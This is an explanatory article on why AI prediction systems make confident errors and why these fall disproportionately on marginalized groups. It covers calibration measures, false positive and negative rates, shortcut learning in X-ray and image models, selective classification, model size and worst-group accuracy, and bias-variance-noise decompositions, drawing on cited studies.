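# Why AI systems make confident errors, and why those errors fall most on marginalized groups

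## What a confident error is, and how errors are compared between groups

Hospitals, lenders, courts and employers use artificial intelligence to make predictions about people, such as whether a patient has a disease, a borrower will repay or a defendant will reoffend. The system gives each prediction a number, and staff or software act on that number. A confident error is a wrong prediction with a high number. It can do more damage than a hesitant error, because people who see a high number have little reason to check the prediction. In many systems, though not all, these errors fall more heavily on marginalized groups, which are groups already disadvantaged in society, for example because of race, sex, disability, poverty, migration status or language.

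### From examples to a decision

Screening for type 2 diabetes is a simple case. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) built risk models from the records of about 18,000 adults in a US health survey. Each record is an example with inputs, such as the person's age and body mass index, and a label, which is the answer the model should learn to give (here, whether the person has diabetes). Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the labels as closely as possible across all the examples. A pattern that holds for most people therefore counts for more than one that holds for a few.

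The finished model takes a new person's inputs and produces a score, in this case an estimated probability of diabetes. A threshold then turns the score into an action. Medical research suggests that patients benefit from screening when their risk is above 1.5%, so a clinic following that advice would screen everyone above 1.5% and nobody below it. People, rather than the model, choose the threshold by weighing the drawbacks of a needless test against the harm of a missed illness.

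A system can have several thresholds. In the hospital programme that Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), patients above the 97th percentile of the risk score automatically qualified for extra care. Patients between the 55th and 97th percentiles were referred to their own doctors, who decided whether they should receive it.

### Confidence and calibration

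Confidence is the probability or score that a system attaches to its own prediction. For a yes-or-no question, it follows directly from the risk score. If a model estimates a patient's risk of diabetes at 1.15%, it predicts "no diabetes" with 98.85% confidence. Some systems withhold a prediction when confidence falls below a threshold, which researchers call abstention, or selective classification. A system's coverage is the share of cases that still receive a prediction.

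Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its results. Of the predictions a well-calibrated model makes with 80% confidence, 80% turn out right. A model can rank people well without being well calibrated. Medical studies often report a ranking measure called AUROC, which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to one without it. Halving every score from a well-calibrated model would not change the ranking or the AUROC, but it would make the probabilities badly wrong. *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking* (Dominique, Lam and colleagues, 2025) makes this point with fertility treatment. A model might separate successful from unsuccessful treatments very well and still give couples the wrong odds of a birth, which adds to their distress if the odds are too low and encourages false hope if they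 are too high.

For any set of predictions, the basic quantities are:

- accuracy = number of correct predictions / number of predictions
- average confidence = sum of the confidence scores / number of predictions
- overconfidence = average confidence − accuracy

A model's overconfidence is its average confidence minus its accuracy, and a negative result means it is underconfident. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) gave eleven language models from 2024 and 2025 six sets of questions and asked how sure they were of their answers. Average confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%, so the models were overconfident by 9 points on average.

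An average like that can hide both overconfidence and underconfidence. In one of the tests, the models guessed a person's age at death and estimated the probability that the guess was within a given number of years. For a margin of one year, their average confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. For a margin of twenty years, their average confidence was 80.5%, and the true probability was 92.0%.

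Expected calibration error (ECE) prevents some of this cancelling. The analyst sorts predictions into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and confidence in each bin, ignores its sign, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and n is the total. Suppose half of a model's predictions carry 90% confidence and are right 80% of the time, while the other half carry 60% confidence and are right 70% of the time. Its overconfidence is zero, but its ECE is 10 points. Because ECE ignores the sign of each gap, it does not show whether a model is too sure or not sure enough, so Michael and colleagues report both overconfidence and ECE.

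### Two ways to be wrong

A yes-or-no prediction can fail in two ways. A false positive flags someone who does not have the outcome in question, and a false negative misses someone who does. Three rates describe how often this happens in a group:

- base rate = people with the outcome / everyone in the group
- false positive rate = people without the outcome whom the system flags / everyone without the outcome
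- false negative rate = people with the outcome whom the system misses / everyone with the outcome

Error rates depend heavily on their denominators. Take 1,000 people, 100 of them ill, and a system that flags 80 of the ill and 90 of the healthy. The false negative rate is 20% and the false positive rate is 10%, yet more than half of the flags are wrong, because 90 of the 170 people flagged are healthy. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) illustrates the difference by comparing the share of innocent people who are in jail with the share of people in jail who are innocent. Both shares count the same innocent prisoners, but they can give very different impressions of how serious the problem is.

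### Calibrated overall, overconfident about a minority

Suppose a model makes one prediction about each of 1,000 people, always with 90% confidence. The majority group has 900 members and the minority has 100.

| Group | People | Right | Wrong | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 900 | 830 | 70 | 92.2% | −2.2 points |
| Minority | 100 | 70 | 30 | 70% | +20 points |
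| Everyone | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 90% | 0 |

The model is perfectly calibrated overall. All its predictions fall in a single bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 90%, so its ECE is zero. But its predictions for the minority are overconfident by 20 points, and the minority are 10% of the people but receive 30% of the errors.

This happens because the overall gap is an average of the group gaps, weighted by group size. Here, 0.9 × (−2.2) + 0.1 × 20 is zero, apart from rounding, so a small underconfidence about the majority cancels a large overconfidence about the minority. The smaller the minority, the less underconfidence this takes. If the minority were 1% of the population, an underconfidence of only 0.2 points about everyone else would cancel the same 20-point gap.

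Kelly and Smyth (2022) proved in *Variable-Based Calibration for Machine Learning Classifiers* that a model choosing between two answers can have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero and still be miscalibrated by 25 points on average when one sorts people by another variable, such as age. With more possible answers, the figure approaches 50 points. They also examined a model that predicted cardiovascular disease. After a standard correction to its scores, its ECE was just 0.74%, but it was underconfident by five points or more for younger patients and significantly overconfident for older ones.

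Even a small gap between estimated and actual risk can change a decision. When Chohlas-Wood and colleagues left race and ethnicity out of their diabetes model, an estimated risk of 1% corresponded to an actual rate of about 0.5% among White people and 1.6% among Asian people. They describe a hypothetical Asian patient, aged 30 and fairly slim, whose estimated risk is 1.15%. The actual rate among such patients is close to 2%. The model's confidence in "no diabetes" is too high by less than one percentage point, which would add little to an ECE. But the screening threshold of 1.5% falls between the estimated and actual rates, so the patient isn't tested.

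In *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*, Rafe and Das (2026) trained a model to predict how 4,591 Americans rated AI's likely impact on a five-point scale, and compared the results across twelve groups defined by race and education. The model was overconfident for every group, by amounts ranging from 1.7 percentage points (people in the "Asian/Other" category with some college education) to 11.6 (Hispanic college graduates). Average confidence stayed between 55.9% and 58.2% across the groups, while accuracy ranged from 44.3% to 54.8%, so the confidence scores barely reflected the model's worse performance on some groups.

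However, the pattern did not simply follow social disadvantage. Overconfidence about White college graduates was 6.2 points, more than for Black college graduates (5.3) and several other minority groups. The pattern did not follow group size either, since the group with the smallest gap had only 144 members. The exact ordering is also uncertain, because the data included only 209 Hispanic college graduates, and an accuracy figure for a group that small could easily be off by several points.

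### Three senses of "disproportionate"

When people say that a system's errors fall disproportionately on a group, they may mean any of three things.

The simplest difference between groups is a higher error rate. In the 1,000-person example, the model is wrong about 30% of the minority and 7.8% of the majority. How informative such a difference is depends on the task. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues argue that it is informative for speech recognition, because there is no general reason to expect one racial group's speech to be much harder to transcribe than another's. Disease risk is different because disease rates differ between groups. A diabetes model that took race into account and used a single 1.5% risk threshold had a false negative rate of 1.7% for White patients and under 0.1% for Asian patients. The rate was higher for White patients because more of those with diabetes had low estimated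 risks, not because of carelessness toward them. When base rates differ, a score calibrated for both groups will usually produce unequal error rates.

A group may also suffer a more harmful kind of error, even if the total number of errors is the same. The best-known figures concern COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants on how likely they are to reoffend. *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (Ramnarayan, 2018) quotes an analysis of the tool by the news organisation ProPublica. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, against 23% of White defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 48% of White defendants as low risk, against 28% of Black defendants. Comparing only overall accuracy would miss this difference, which matters because a defendant can lose their freedom through a false positive,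 whereas a false negative works in their favour.

Which errors cause harm depends on how a system is used. In disease screening, most of the harm comes from false negatives. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* therefore matches each measure to the harm at stake, and compares plain accuracy only when a mistake is equally bad for everyone, such as when giving people left-handed or right-handed scissors.

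Finally, the same error may harm one person more than another. Ramnarayan argues that wrongly refusing a loan to a qualified applicant does more harm if the applicant is poor, because an extra dollar is worth more to someone who has few. On this view, a lender's false negative rate should be lower for poorer applicants, rather than equal for everyone. This rule is difficult to apply because somebody has to estimate how much harm each mistake does, and that takes a lot of data if the harm depends on many characteristics of the person. Altman, Wood and Vayena (2018), in *A Harm-Reduction Framework for Algorithmic Fairness*, state the principle more broadly: a decision is unfair when members of disadvantaged groups bear more harm than others for the social benefits it brings.

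### Sure and wrong, or right about the wrong thing

All the measures so far compare predictions with labels, but labels often do not record what matters. A model can therefore work badly for a group even when it is not overconfident in predicting the label.

The hospital programme was meant for patients with complex health needs, but its algorithm predicted the cost of their care. Those predictions were well calibrated for both races. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. Yet at the 97th percentile, where enrolment became automatic, Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score because the health system spent less on them than on equally sick White patients.

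*More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) calls this label bias, defined as a systematic mismatch between the recorded label and the thing of interest that differs between groups. Random mistakes in the labels do not count. In another example, from the diabetes survey, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues trained a model using whether a doctor had ever diagnosed diabetes as the only label. The model underestimated the true risk for every group, and most of all for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, even though race and ethnicity were among its inputs. The researchers could see this only because everyone in the survey had also taken a blood test. A calibration audit based on the doctors' diagnoses would have found nothing wrong.

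Four causes account for most of the errors described here, and they often occur together. First, models tend to be overconfident about kinds of cases that were rare in training. Second, thin or noisy data about a group make predictions about its members less accurate, whether or not the confidence scores reflect this. Third, proxy variables lead a model to predict or use something its designers did not intend. A target proxy is a recorded quantity that a model learns to predict in place of the one that matters, such as cost in place of illness. An input proxy, such as a postcode, a name or a dialect, carries information about group membership. Fourth, a threshold can produce more false positives or false negatives in one group than in another, even when the scores are calibrated.

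Distinguishing the causes matters because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. In the experiments in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), leaving a disadvantaged group out of the training data had no clear effect on fairness when the labels were unbiased. But when the group's labels were even fairly weakly biased, omitting the group completely could leave it better off.

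## Why models are most often sure and wrong on cases that were rare in training

Most systems that classify images or text are neural networks, layered formulas with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers. Standard training pushes a network towards high confidence on its training cases but does little to limit its confidence on unfamiliar ones. The resulting errors are most concentrated when the network relies on a shortcut that works for most of the training data but fails for a small group.

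### How training raises confidence

For each possible answer, a network computes a raw score called a logit. A formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

probability of answer k = e^(logit of k) / sum of e^(logit) over all answers

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. With two possible answers, a lead of 1 gives the leading answer a probability of 73%, a lead of 3 gives it 95%, and a lead of 5 gives it 99.3%. The network's confidence is the probability of the leading answer.

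Training usually relies on a penalty called cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct answer. The penalty is 0.51 at a probability of 60%, 0.11 at 90% and 0.01 at 99%, and it reaches zero only at 100%. Confident mistakes bring large penalties, such as 4.6 when the model gives the correct answer a probability of just 1%.

In principle, this rule produces probabilities that match actual frequencies. If 70 of 100 indistinguishable patients have a disease, the average penalty is lowest when the model gives each of them a 70% risk. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) notes that minimising cross-entropy guarantees perfect calibration when data are unlimited.

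Real training sets are finite, and a large network can fit one almost perfectly. It may tell the 70 patients from the other 30 by accidental details of their records. Training penalizes confident mistakes, but once the network classifies every training case correctly, there are none left to penalize. Doubling all the logits would then reduce the penalty on every case, so training keeps pushing the probabilities towards 0 and 1. But the network still misclassifies some new patients, and larger logits make it more confident in those errors too.

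Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, observed this in a 110-layer network that sorted small photographs into 100 categories. Late in training, its error rate on new photographs fell from 29% to 27%, but its probabilities for the same photographs got worse, as measured by cross-entropy. The finished network had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 12.7%, compared with 4.9% for a less accurate five-layer network of an older design.

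The result was surprising because research from 2005 had found that neural networks were usually well calibrated on yes-or-no questions. Guo and colleagues found ECEs of roughly 4% to 10% in most of their tests on images and text. Calibration got worse as they made networks deeper or wider. It improved as they strengthened weight decay, a penalty on large internal numbers, even well past the setting that gave the best accuracy. They reported that larger networks and weaker penalties go together with overconfidence, but did not claim to have proved that either causes it.

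They also popularised a correction called temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a single number chosen on held-out examples. It cut the 110-layer network's ECE from 12.7% to 1.0% without changing any of its answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still calls it the simplest and most effective correction of its kind.

Temperature scaling adjusts a model's confidence by the same number for everyone, so if the model is underconfident about a majority and overconfident about a minority, it can't fix both. In yes-or-no tasks, it also leaves predictions in the same order of confidence, so an error that ranked among the most confident predictions stays there.

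Much simpler models can also be overconfident when data is scarce. In the newsletter post *The calibration failure you can predict before training*, valeman fitted logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to artificial data that met all its assumptions. The model was well calibrated with 20,000 cases and 50 inputs but badly overconfident with 2,000 cases and 200 inputs, because having few cases per input makes the fitted weights too large. This is a particular concern for small groups, since a model has few records from which to learn patterns specific to them.

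### Inputs unlike the training data

Ordinary training has no examples whose correct answer is "none of these". Every example has a label, and the penalty always falls as the model gives that label more probability. A network's response to unfamiliar inputs is therefore a by-product of its design.

For one very common design, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the by-product is extreme confidence. ReLU networks are built from units that turn negative numbers into zero and leave positive numbers alone. The proof runs as follows:

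1. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, every logit follows a straight line as the input changes.
2. Multiply an input by larger and larger numbers. Because there are only finitely many regions, the input eventually enters one that it never leaves.
3. From then on, the logits change at constant but different rates, so one answer's lead over the others grows without limit.
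4. Softmax turns an ever-larger lead into a probability that approaches 100%.

The result holds for almost every starting input, as long as no two logits follow parallel lines in the final region. Temperature scaling cannot prevent it, because dividing the logits by a fixed number only means the input has to move further before confidence reaches the same level.

The theorem does not strictly apply to digital images, because pixel values have a maximum, so the researchers also tested real networks. One had learned to recognise ten kinds of animals and vehicles. Its average confidence was 95% on new photographs of those things, 80% on photographs of house numbers and 82.5% on blurry random noise. Its confidence fell on the unfamiliar images but remained far too high, since complete uncertainty among ten answers would be 10%.

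People from a group that was rare in training resemble the people in the training data in most respects, so slightly unfamiliar images are a more relevant test than random noise. Hein and colleagues retrained the network, adding noise images and penalizing confidence on them. Its confidence on noise dropped to 10%, with no loss of accuracy on its original task. But its average confidence on ordinary photographs from a related collection with different categories barely changed, staying at 76%.

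### What later work found

Results from newer designs weaken the claim that modern networks are generally overconfident. Minderer and colleagues compared 180 image classifiers and found that several recent families were both more accurate and better calibrated than the networks of 2017. The best included vision transformers, which use a design first developed for language.

Model size mattered less than the earlier work had suggested. Within most families, larger models were slightly worse calibrated on familiar kinds of photographs. They were better calibrated on altered or unusual images, such as blurred photographs and drawings. More training data did not consistently improve calibration. When the researchers increased one family's initial training set from 1.3 million to 300 million images, accuracy rose but calibration after temperature scaling hardly changed.

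*Curved Representation Space of Vision Transformers* (2022) reports that transformers were underconfident on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, while older convolutional networks were overconfident.

Overconfidence is therefore a common but not inevitable result of training. These findings are averages over whole collections of images, though, and a model that is well calibrated on average can still be badly miscalibrated on a minority of them.

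### The tube in the X-ray

A model can also be confidently wrong about a group without overfitting its training data. Pleural effusion is a build-up of fluid around the lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a chest tube. Many of a hospital's archived X-rays that show the fluid therefore also show a tube, and a model trained to find the fluid can score well by detecting the tube instead.

This is a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the answer for most training cases but fails for some group. Here it fails for patients who have fluid but no tube, because the model predicts "no fluid" when there is no tube. These patients may still be undiagnosed and untreated, and they have the most to gain from a correct prediction.

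Suppose that in 90% of X-rays, a device and fluid are either both present or both absent. A model that looked only for the device would be right 90% of the time. If it gave every prediction 90% confidence, it would be perfectly calibrated overall, yet it would be wrong about every patient with fluid and no device. For those patients, it would be overconfident by 90 percentage points.

Training a model for average performance does not discourage such shortcuts. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves, for a simplified class of models, that relying on a spurious correlation can improve predictions on new data of the same kind as the training data. The shortcut causes harm when the model is applied to exceptions, or used in a setting where they are more common.

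*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) reviews research that has found such shortcuts in many standard tests. The misleading clue may be an image's background, an unusual word or a habit of clinical practice. It may also be a person's gender or race, if that correlates with the label in the training data.

### Confident errors in the worst group

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, examined how confident these errors are. They trained standard networks on five datasets with known spurious correlations, then let the networks abstain when confidence was low. Each group is one combination of correct answer and misleading clue. The table gives the smallest group in each dataset.

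| Dataset | Question | Misleading clue | Smallest group | Size in training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Is this celebrity's hair blond? | Gender | Blond men | 1,387 of 162,770 |
| CivilComments | Is this online comment toxic? | Mention of a Christian identity | Toxic comments with such a mention | 2,446 of 269,038 |
| Waterbirds | Is this a waterbird or a landbird? | Water or land in the background | Waterbirds on land | 56 of 4,795 |
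| CheXpert-device | Is there fluid around the lung? | A support device, such as a chest tube | Fluid without a device | 5,467 of 112,100 |
| MultiNLI | Does one sentence imply or contradict another, or neither? | Negation words, such as "never" | Implied sentences with a negation | 1,521 of 206,175 |

These groups are so small that errors on them barely affect average accuracy. A model could misclassify every blond man in the CelebA training set and still be more than 99% accurate.

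In the first four datasets, the model tended to be least accurate on the smallest group. In MultiNLI, it tended instead to be least accurate on pairs of sentences that contained a negation but neither implied nor contradicted each other, so rarity alone does not determine which group has the lowest accuracy.

The experiments by Jones and colleagues provide evidence about how confident errors arise, but they do not measure how much those errors harm marginalized groups. Only CelebA divides people by a demographic trait, and blond male celebrities are not a marginalized group. CivilComments concerns the religious identity mentioned in a comment, not the writer's identity. The X-ray groups are clinical, and the other two datasets do not divide people at all. A community with poor access to care might well have more untreated patients, but Jones and colleagues did not examine that. Two of the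 datasets also exaggerate the problem by design. Waterbirds uses images of birds pasted onto backgrounds, and Jones and colleagues selected X-rays so that device and fluid matched in 90% of the training examples.

Everyone in the group "fluid without a device" has the condition, so the model's error rate on that group is its false negative rate for patients without a device, which matters in practice.

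#### The margin distribution

To see where the errors lie, the researchers gave each prediction a margin. The margin equals the model's confidence if the prediction is right, and minus its confidence if the prediction is wrong. For yes-or-no questions, they put confidence on a scale that starts at zero:

confidence = ½ × ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the probability of the chosen answer. A probability of 50% gives a confidence of 0, 90% gives 1.1 and 99% gives 2.3. A wrong answer with a probability of 99% therefore has a margin of −2.3.

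A system that abstains below a threshold t makes no prediction when the margin lies between −t and t. Its accuracy on the remaining cases is:

accuracy = share with margin of at least t / (share with margin of at least t + share with margin of −t or less)

Raising the threshold removes right and wrong predictions together. Accuracy improves only if the wrong ones disappear at a faster rate.

If a large group's margins form a bell curve centred on 1, with a standard deviation of 1, 84% of the predictions are right without abstention. With a threshold of 1, accuracy rises to 96%. If a smaller group's margins form a curve of the same shape centred on −0.5, accuracy starts at 31% and falls to 18% at the same threshold, so most of the confident predictions for that group are wrong.

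Jones and colleagues proved more generally that, for a broad family of symmetric distributions, raising the threshold steadily improves accuracy if accuracy starts above 50% and steadily reduces it if accuracy starts below 50%.

In all five real datasets, the worst group's margins were shifted towards the negative side, with a disproportionate number of confident errors, which abstention does not catch.

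#### What happened when the models abstained

Average accuracy rose on every dataset as the models answered fewer cases. The results for the worst groups were much less encouraging.

On CelebA, the worst group's accuracy started below 50% and fell further as the confidence threshold rose, so the more confident the model was about someone in this group, the more likely it was to be wrong. On Waterbirds, CivilComments and the X-rays, the worst group's accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

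MultiNLI had the best outcome, because every group gained as coverage fell. When the model answered only half of the cases, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. Abstention cut the second group's error rate by over three-quarters but the worst group's by less than a third.

Some of this widening might be inevitable because the first group started lower. To check, the researchers calculated what would happen if the same numbers of right and wrong answers were kept overall, but chosen at random regardless of group. The real systems did substantially worse than this for the worst group. The pattern was similar when the researchers measured confidence another way, by randomly switching off parts of the network and checking how much the probability varied.

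Training models to do well on the worst group instead of on average largely removed the problem, but this requires group labels for the training data. The result suggests that the problem comes from what the models had learned, not from abstention itself.

### Whether larger models help

A larger network has more capacity to learn the real signs of fluid or the real shape of a waterbird, but also to memorise exceptions to a shortcut. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, found that larger networks can memorise the exceptions instead of learning the real features.

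Researchers trained networks of different widths on CelebA, giving extra weight to the rare groups so that each group counted equally. The narrowest network misclassified 25.6% of new photographs from the worst group. The widest networks made no errors on their training data and had better average accuracy, but they misclassified more than 60% of new photographs from the worst group. On Waterbirds, the worst group's error rate was 26.6% for the best small model and at least 42.4% for models large enough to fit all the training data.

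Their explanation is that training favours solutions that require less memorising. Suppose that a shortcut fails on 50 of 1,000 training images, while the genuine signs are noisy and mislead the model on 150. A large network can reach zero training errors either way, but it has to memorise only 50 images if it relies on the shortcut, compared with 150 if it relies on the genuine signs. Memorising 50 photographs of waterbirds on land does not help it recognise a new one. Because the network gets every training example right, its training results do not reveal the problem.

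Simulations supported this account. Larger models made more errors on the worst group only when that group was small and the misleading clue was clearer than the genuine one. When the groups were the same size, larger models did better. Discarding most of the majority's examples had a similar effect on real data. The worst group's error rate fell to 15.1% when a large network was trained on only 3.4% of the CelebA training set, chosen to balance the groups.

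The finding applies to training that gives rare groups extra weight, which is not how most developers train models. Sagawa and colleagues found that under ordinary training, models of every size had high error rates for the worst group. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, then tested ordinary training more widely, on several kinds of image and language models. Larger models were generally no worse for the worst group. Among models already trained on other data, larger ones did consistently better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, but size made little difference on CelebA. Models trained from scratch did not improve with size.

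In the largest recent comparison, *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 models that learn from captioned web images and classify a photograph by matching it to short descriptions. One test was hair colour in CelebA. In another, UrbanCars, the models classify a car as an urban or a country type when both the background and a nearby object may mislead. For example, a pickup truck might appear on a city street beside a traffic light.

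To isolate the effect of size, the researchers compared models that otherwise had the same design and training data:

| Measure | Average change with a larger model | Comparisons that improved | Comparisons that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy on ImageNet | +2.6 points | 25 | 1 |
| Worst-group accuracy on CelebA | −0.6 points | 10 | 16 |
| Worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars | −4.2 points | 12 | 13 |

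Larger models almost always had better overall accuracy, but they did not reliably do better on the worst group. On UrbanCars, worst-group accuracy fell on average with size, but this is weak evidence that larger models do worse, because the comparisons split almost evenly between rises and falls and the swings were very large. In one series, worst-group accuracy fell from 82% to 34% and then rose to 50% as the models grew.

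Across all 194 models, size correlated more strongly with accuracy for cars whose surroundings matched their type (0.52) than for cars with both a misleading background and a misleading object (0.16). For the amount of training data, the two correlations were almost equal, at 0.53 and 0.54. More data therefore seems more likely to help than a larger model, although these correlations do not separate the effect of data from other differences between the models.

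Sarridis and colleagues also attribute gains of up to 25 points for the worst group to careful filtering of the training data, but the evidence for this is weaker. Models trained on one filtered dataset averaged 78.7% on the worst group in UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for an unfiltered dataset of similar size. However, another filtered dataset of that size averaged only 49.7%, and on CelebA the first two datasets both gave about 78%.

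The CelebA results show that failure on a rare group is avoidable. Jones and colleagues' standard network was right about fewer than half of the blond men, while one family of models in the 2026 tests averaged 87% on its worst group. Those models never trained on CelebA's lopsided hair-colour labels, which may be part of the reason. The tests measured only accuracy, and they covered models with up to 3.6 billion adjustable numbers, far fewer than the largest current systems have. It is still unknown whether larger models are also less confident when they get the worst group wrong.

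## How thin and noisy data raise error rates for some groups

A model can have a high error rate for a group even without relying on a misleading shortcut. The group may be too small to influence what the model learns, the training set may include too few of its members, or the records may contain too little information about each person. Collecting more data of the same kind fixes only the shortage of members.

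### Why the best average fit favours the majority

Suppose a model has to give everyone the same estimate of the risk of some outcome. The outcome occurs for 20% of the majority, who make up 95% of the population, and for 60% of the minority, who make up the other 5%. Training chooses the estimate, c, that minimises the average squared error. Leaving out a part that does not depend on c, that error is:

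0.95 × (c − 0.2)² + 0.05 × (c − 0.6)²

The error is lowest when c equals the population average, which is 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.22. This estimate is off by 0.02 for the majority and by 0.38 for the minority.

Taking the minority into account barely improves the fit. An estimate of 0.20, which ignores the minority completely, gives an error of 0.0080, compared with 0.0076 for the best estimate. An estimate of 0.40 would be equally wrong for both groups but would raise the error to 0.0400.

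The model is also overconfident about the minority. It puts the risk at 22%, so it predicts "no" with 78% confidence. That prediction is right for 80% of the majority but only 40% of the minority, so it is underconfident by 2 points for the majority and overconfident by 38 points for the minority.

A training set a hundred times as large would still give an estimate of 0.22 if the proportions stayed the same. An input that distinguished the two groups would help, provided the model could use it. Real models have many inputs and are rarely this constrained, but they are still pulled towards the majority's pattern when patterns differ between groups and the model can't fit both.

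### Bias, variance and noise

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, divide a group's error rate into parts with different remedies. They imagine training the same kind of model many times, each time on a new random sample from the same population. The parts are:

- noise: the error that would remain with the best possible prediction from the available inputs
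- bias: the error that arises because the model's typical prediction, across all those training sets, differs from the best possible one
- variance: the error that arises because the prediction changes from one training set to another

"Bias" here is a statistical term and does not imply prejudice. Noise includes both recording mistakes and the effects of everything that influences the outcome but is missing from the inputs.

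With squared error, the parts simply add up:

error for a group = noise + bias + variance

The gap in error between two groups is therefore the sum of the differences in noise, bias and variance. The formula for yes-or-no errors is similar, except that variance reduces the error where the typical prediction differs from the best one, because any change of answer is then an improvement.

The table below applies this to the minority in the two-group example, comparing a model that uses one estimate for everyone with a model that learns a separate estimate for each group.

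| Model | People in training set | Noise | Bias | Variance | Total error for the minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared estimate | 1,000 | 0.2400 | 0.1444 | 0.0002 | 0.3846 |
| Shared estimate | 100,000 | 0.2400 | 0.1444 | 0.0000 | 0.3844 |
| Separate estimates | 1,000 | 0.2400 | 0 | 0.0048 | 0.2448 |
| Separate estimates | 100,000 | 0.2400 | 0 | 0.0000 | 0.2400 |

Adding people reduces the variance but not the bias. Separate estimates remove the bias, but at first they increase the variance, because the minority's estimate then depends on 50 people instead of 1,000. In practice, the added variance can outweigh the removed bias. When Chen and colleagues trained a separate model for each group, error rates rose for all of them.

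The minority's noise stays at 0.24 in every row. The majority's is 0.16, because an outcome with a 20% risk is easier to predict than one with a 60% risk. Even a perfect model would therefore leave a gap of 0.08. Only new inputs that help predict who will have the outcome could reduce the noise. Chen and colleagues proved that whenever noise differs between two groups, no model can have equal expected errors for both unless someone adds information or accepts worse predictions than necessary.

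Developers can estimate variance by retraining on different samples. But as *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) points out, they often can't measure noise or bias directly, because nobody has the best possible model for comparison. A practical alternative is to plot a group's error rate against the number of training examples, n, and fit a curve:

error = α × n^(−β) + δ

The first term shrinks as the training set grows. The floor, δ, consists of noise and any remaining bias. If the floor is higher for one group, some of the gap will persist however much data of the same kind developers collect.

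Chen and colleagues tried this on three tasks and got quite different results. For one task, a model used 32,561 census records to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. It missed 44.8% of the women who did and 38.8% of the men. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 records cut the gap in false negative rates by 40%, but judging by the fitted curve, a gap of about 4 percentage points would remain even with unlimited data. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women and only 15.7% of high-earning men, so more detailed job categories might help. However, the model made more errors about men overall, and estimates of noise were also higher for men.

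Another model used clinical notes from 25,879 intensive-care patients to predict who would die in hospital. Hispanic patients had the lowest error rate, although they made up only 3.4% of the data and White patients made up 70.8%. Larger training sets narrowed some of the differences between ethnic groups, but error rates among cancer patients still ranged from 12% to 30% across the groups.

The third task was to predict book ratings from the text of reviews. The squared error was 0.358 for books by women and 0.224 for books by men. Here the results suggested that more reviews of books by the less represented gender could eliminate the gap.

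### X-rays with too few women or too few men

Group size and difficulty are often correlated in real data, which makes it hard to tell what causes a gap in error rates. In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) therefore trained networks to detect 14 chest diseases using training sets in which women supplied 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the X-rays. They kept the number of images the same, along with the number of cases of each disease for men and women. They repeated the experiment 20 times with different random selections.

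Networks trained to detect disease in X-rays of one sex did worse on the other. When one sex made up only 25% of the training images, average performance on that sex was significantly worse than with a balanced mix. A balanced mix had half as many images of each sex as a single-sex set but did not measurably reduce performance on either, presumably because much of what the network learns about a disease applies to both sexes. The pattern also appeared in a second X-ray collection and with two other network designs.

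The experiment is good evidence that under-representation can itself cause worse performance. Its main source, a public collection of 112,120 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), was far less unbalanced, with 43.5% of the images from women. Ethnic minorities often make up well under a quarter of the records, as in the intensive-care data, but the experiment did not test whether ethnic imbalance has the same effect. Larrazabal and colleagues also measured only how well the networks ranked patients (AUROC), which does not show whether the networks were overconfident.

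### Software that guesses gender from a face

The best-known evidence about commercial products is *Gender Shades*, a 2018 audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru of software that classifies faces as male or female. According to *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), the audit found that the products were almost perfect on lighter-skinned men but misclassified more than 30% of darker-skinned women. The 2026 paper attributes the failure to unbalanced training data and to the way vendors evaluated their products. Averaging error rates over all women, or over all darker-skinned people, would have made the problem look smaller.

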